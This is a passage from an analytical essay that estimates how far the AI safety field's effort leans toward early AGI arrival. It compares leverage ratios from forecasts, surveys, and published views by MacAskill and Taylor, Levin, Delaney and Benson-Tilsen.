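The early period is also too broad for the latest forecasts. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Nikola Jurkovic (2026) gives a median arrival date for superintelligence of perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows it down. He wants nontechnical people to lobby AI companies or California for a pause or a much slower pace within 6 to 12 months, and to lobby the federal government if there is an incident much worse than the Hugging Face attack. He thinks most nontechnical people in AI safety aren't doing anything likely to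 help that soon.

He gives no count, but his complaint could be true even if 60% of effort went to preparing for arrival by 2030. Suppose 10 of those 60 percentage points go to work that would help if AI arrived in 2027, and 50 to work that would help only if it arrived in 2028–2030. To justify that split, someone who gives each period a 25% chance would have to believe that effort is worth five times as much in the later one. That contradicts the usual argument that leverage is highest for the earliest dates. More likely, people haven't had time to change their plans.

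### Could early effort be worth eight times as much?

Few people have published a leverage ratio, but Trevor Levin gives one in *Timelines to what?*, his article about the value of a master's degree. He multiplies impact by 3 if the key decisions come before 2029 and by a third if they come after 2036, a ratio of 9 to 1. He adapted these numbers from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey at the funder Coefficient Giving.

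Levin's periods are further apart than the ones used here. If half the probability of early arrival falls before 2029, and a third of the probability of late arrival falls in 2034–2036, his multipliers average 2 for early arrival and about 0.56 for late. The ratio is then 3.6, less than half the ratio that the 60/25/15 split requires. Levin isn't sure the field's allocation is far from the one his numbers imply.

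Putting more effort into early arrival could be justified because late arrival leaves more time for other people to help. The calculation so far ignores that future work. Suppose the field's present effort is 100 units, with 60 on early arrival and 15 on late. If people will add another 100 units on late arrival before it happens, an extra unit now adds to a total of 115 rather than 15. Since late arrival is twice as likely as early, the ratio needed to justify the split becomes 2 × 60 / 115, or about 1. If people will add only 30 units, the ratio is about 2.7.

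Future work by others could therefore explain the whole eightfold ratio, even if a given amount of progress matters equally in both cases. A field that has been growing by more than 20% a year could easily supply that much work. But if nobody starts a slow line of research now, there may be no one to expand it later, which is why Cotton-Barratt's second model favoured late arrival.

Delaney lists other reasons to focus on early arrival. People can better predict who will build the AI and how if it arrives soon, and they can switch from early plans to late ones more easily than the reverse. Other reasons favor focusing on late arrival. Many people in AI safety are still junior and will have more influence later, international agreements may need many steps that can't all happen at once, and a future US administration may be more willing to regulate. He thinks the reasons to focus on early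 arrival are slightly stronger and suggests focusing on the 30th percentile of one's timeline distribution. For the typical summit respondent, that falls in 2031, only about two years before the respondent's median.

Two of Delaney's considerations depend on how likely catastrophe is. If the overall risk is low, much of it probably comes from unusually early arrival, so people who want to prevent catastrophe should focus on that scenario. If the risk is very high, the cases in which humanity survives are probably those in which AI arrives late, and work on those cases may do more good.

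In a simple model, a given amount of work reduces the odds of catastrophe by the same proportion regardless of when AI arrives. For small changes, the reduction in probability is then proportional to r(1 − r), where r is the risk of catastrophe. Work therefore reduces the probability most when r is 50%, and little when catastrophe is nearly certain or nearly impossible.

Two people could agree about arrival dates and still want opposite allocations because they disagree about risk. An optimist might put the risk at 20% under early arrival and 2% under late arrival. For her, r(1 − r) is 0.16 in the early case and about 0.02 in the late case, so early effort is worth about eight times as much. A pessimist who puts the risks at 99% and 80% gets 0.0099 and 0.16, so late effort is worth about 16 times as much.

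The median summit respondent gave a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. If all of that risk comes from AI, this model can produce a ratio of eight for her only if she puts the risk under late arrival at about 3% or less, which means nearly all the danger comes from AI arriving by 2033. She could believe that, but most people who reach a ratio of eight probably also rely on neglect or predictability.

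### Forethought's comparison of 2027, 2035 and 2045

William MacAskill and Mia Taylor's January 2026 note for Forethought is the most careful attempt to compare leverage across dates. They separate reducing the risk of AI takeover from improving the future that follows if there is no takeover. The value of reducing the risk is the size of the reduction multiplied by how good that future would be. The value of improving the future, for example by preventing a coup carried out with AI, is the size of the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover.

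MacAskill and Taylor accept that there is more room to reduce takeover risk if AI arrives early. They think the risk is higher in that case because AI is likely to improve faster once it automates research. People would have less time to react, and trusted weaker models would be less able to constrain stronger ones.

On the other hand, later arrival gives the field more time to grow. MacAskill and Taylor estimate that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, it would be between two and six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. Funders might also be able to pay for AI workers, and could add them much faster than human staff.

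To compare how good the future would be without a takeover, each of them estimated four probabilities for each date when companies might fully automate AI research. Each probability is conditional on the outcomes in the rows above it going well.

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | Taylor: 2035 | Taylor: 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | MacAskill: 2035 | MacAskill: 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
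| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding later failures of moral reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| All four | 21% | 27% | 16% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 4.2% |

MacAskill and Taylor give Taylor's total for 2045 as 14%, but her four figures multiply to 16%. The correction doesn't change the order of the dates. Both rate 2035 highest, and the 30–50% advantage they give it over 2027 comes from these ratings. They rate 2045 lower mainly because they think China is more likely to lead by then, and that a good future is less likely if an authoritarian country leads.

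With the corrected totals, the future is worth 4% to 34% more in the 2027 case than in the 2045 case. To have eight times as much leverage in 2027 as in 2045, a researcher would therefore have to reduce takeover risk by roughly six to eight times as much. The future is worth more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, so the same leverage ratio between 2027 and 2035 would require her to reduce the risk by 10 to 13 times as much in 2027.

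MacAskill and Taylor don't estimate how much risk anyone can remove. They think experienced people may do better with early arrival, but those people would need an advantage of only 30–50% over 2035. They also say they might have put 2027 first if they had made their estimates on another day. Their comparison therefore can't rule out a ratio of eight, but gives it little support.

They expect leverage to peak closer to two years away for direct work on takeover risk, closer to ten for funding that work, and later still for improving society's long-run prospects, so an outsider should solve for leverage separately for each kind of work. A 60/25/15 split might suit people who monitor today's models but would be hard to defend for people working on long-run prospects.

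Of the summit's 59 respondents, 43 wanted more resources for preventing a few people from using AI to seize power, more than favoured any other option. MacAskill and Taylor's scheme classes that work as improving the future. If the work got those resources and leaders accepted the scheme, the field should put more of its effort into preparing for later arrival, even if forecasts stayed the same. Greenblatt, who generally favours work aimed at early arrival, isn't convinced that leverage is higher for later dates even for preventing such seizures of power.

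### Projects for twenty or fifty years from now

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that a field can end up with too little slow work even when its members agree on the right probabilities and leverage. If all funders and researchers choose from the top of the same list of priorities, they will all choose projects that help within ten years. Nobody checks what the others have already covered, so a project that would help in thirty years gets nothing. People then stop proposing slow projects because they don't expect funding, and funders see no good ones to support.

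Suppose everyone accepts the probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50% and thinks effort is worth three times as much under early arrival as in either other period. Multiplying probability by value gives weights of 75, 25 and 50, so a coordinated field would divide its effort 50/17/33. If each person instead chooses the period with the largest weight, everyone works on early arrival. An outsider who inferred leverage from that allocation would get an infinite ratio, although everyone believed it was three. A very high ratio may therefore reflect a lack of coordination rather than an extreme belief.

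Benson-Tilsen's own forecast is much later than the summit's. He gives AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving within about 10 to 15 years and puts his median around 2075. This is partly because he thinks language models can't form and rework concepts as people do. That view has been harder to defend since an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, as Mother Jones reported in November 2026. His argument about coordination requires only that late arrival has some weight and that people follow the same list, so it doesn't depend on his dates.

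He also thinks nobody could solve alignment within five years, so people who can't help with early arrival should work on things that would help in twenty or fifty years. His main example is making people more intelligent. On this view, most researchers could do almost nothing to improve the outcome of early arrival, however likely it is. Mowshowitz also thinks superintelligence in 2027 would probably go badly, but he concludes that people should try to gain time. Their disagreement may therefore depend more on whether slowing AI down is feasible than on when AI arrives.

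### Reporting the result

A useful report gives a range for the leverage ratio, along with the split of effort, the forecasts and the dates of both. It should state which event the forecasters were predicting and whether they are the same people whose effort the outsider counted. Publishing the weights before they are divided by any probabilities lets readers substitute their own forecasts.

Using the invented split and the February forecasts, a report could say that the field acts as if effort were worth about 4 to 14 times as much under early arrival as under late arrival, with a central figure of 8. That range reflects only uncertainty about the split. Doubling the relative tractability of early problems would halve every figure. Accounting for future work by others could reduce the central figure even further, to about 1, so the report should include this adjustment beside the headline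 number.

The report should also say what would overturn the finding. The field would no longer appear to favor early arrival more than its probability justifies if coders moved 35 of the 60 early points to late arrival, or if early arrival were four times as likely as late arrival. In the February forecasts, it is half as likely.

The field leans towards early arrival, but whether it leans too far depends on how much leverage is believable. If a reader accepts ratios of 4 to 2 to 1 for early, middle and late arrival, the February probabilities give a sensible split of 50/25/25, and the field would be putting ten percentage points too much into early arrival. In a field of about 1,400 full-time equivalents, Ord's suspicion that some people are betting too heavily on early arrival would then amount to about 140 people's work. A reader who accepts a ratio of 8 would find no excess.
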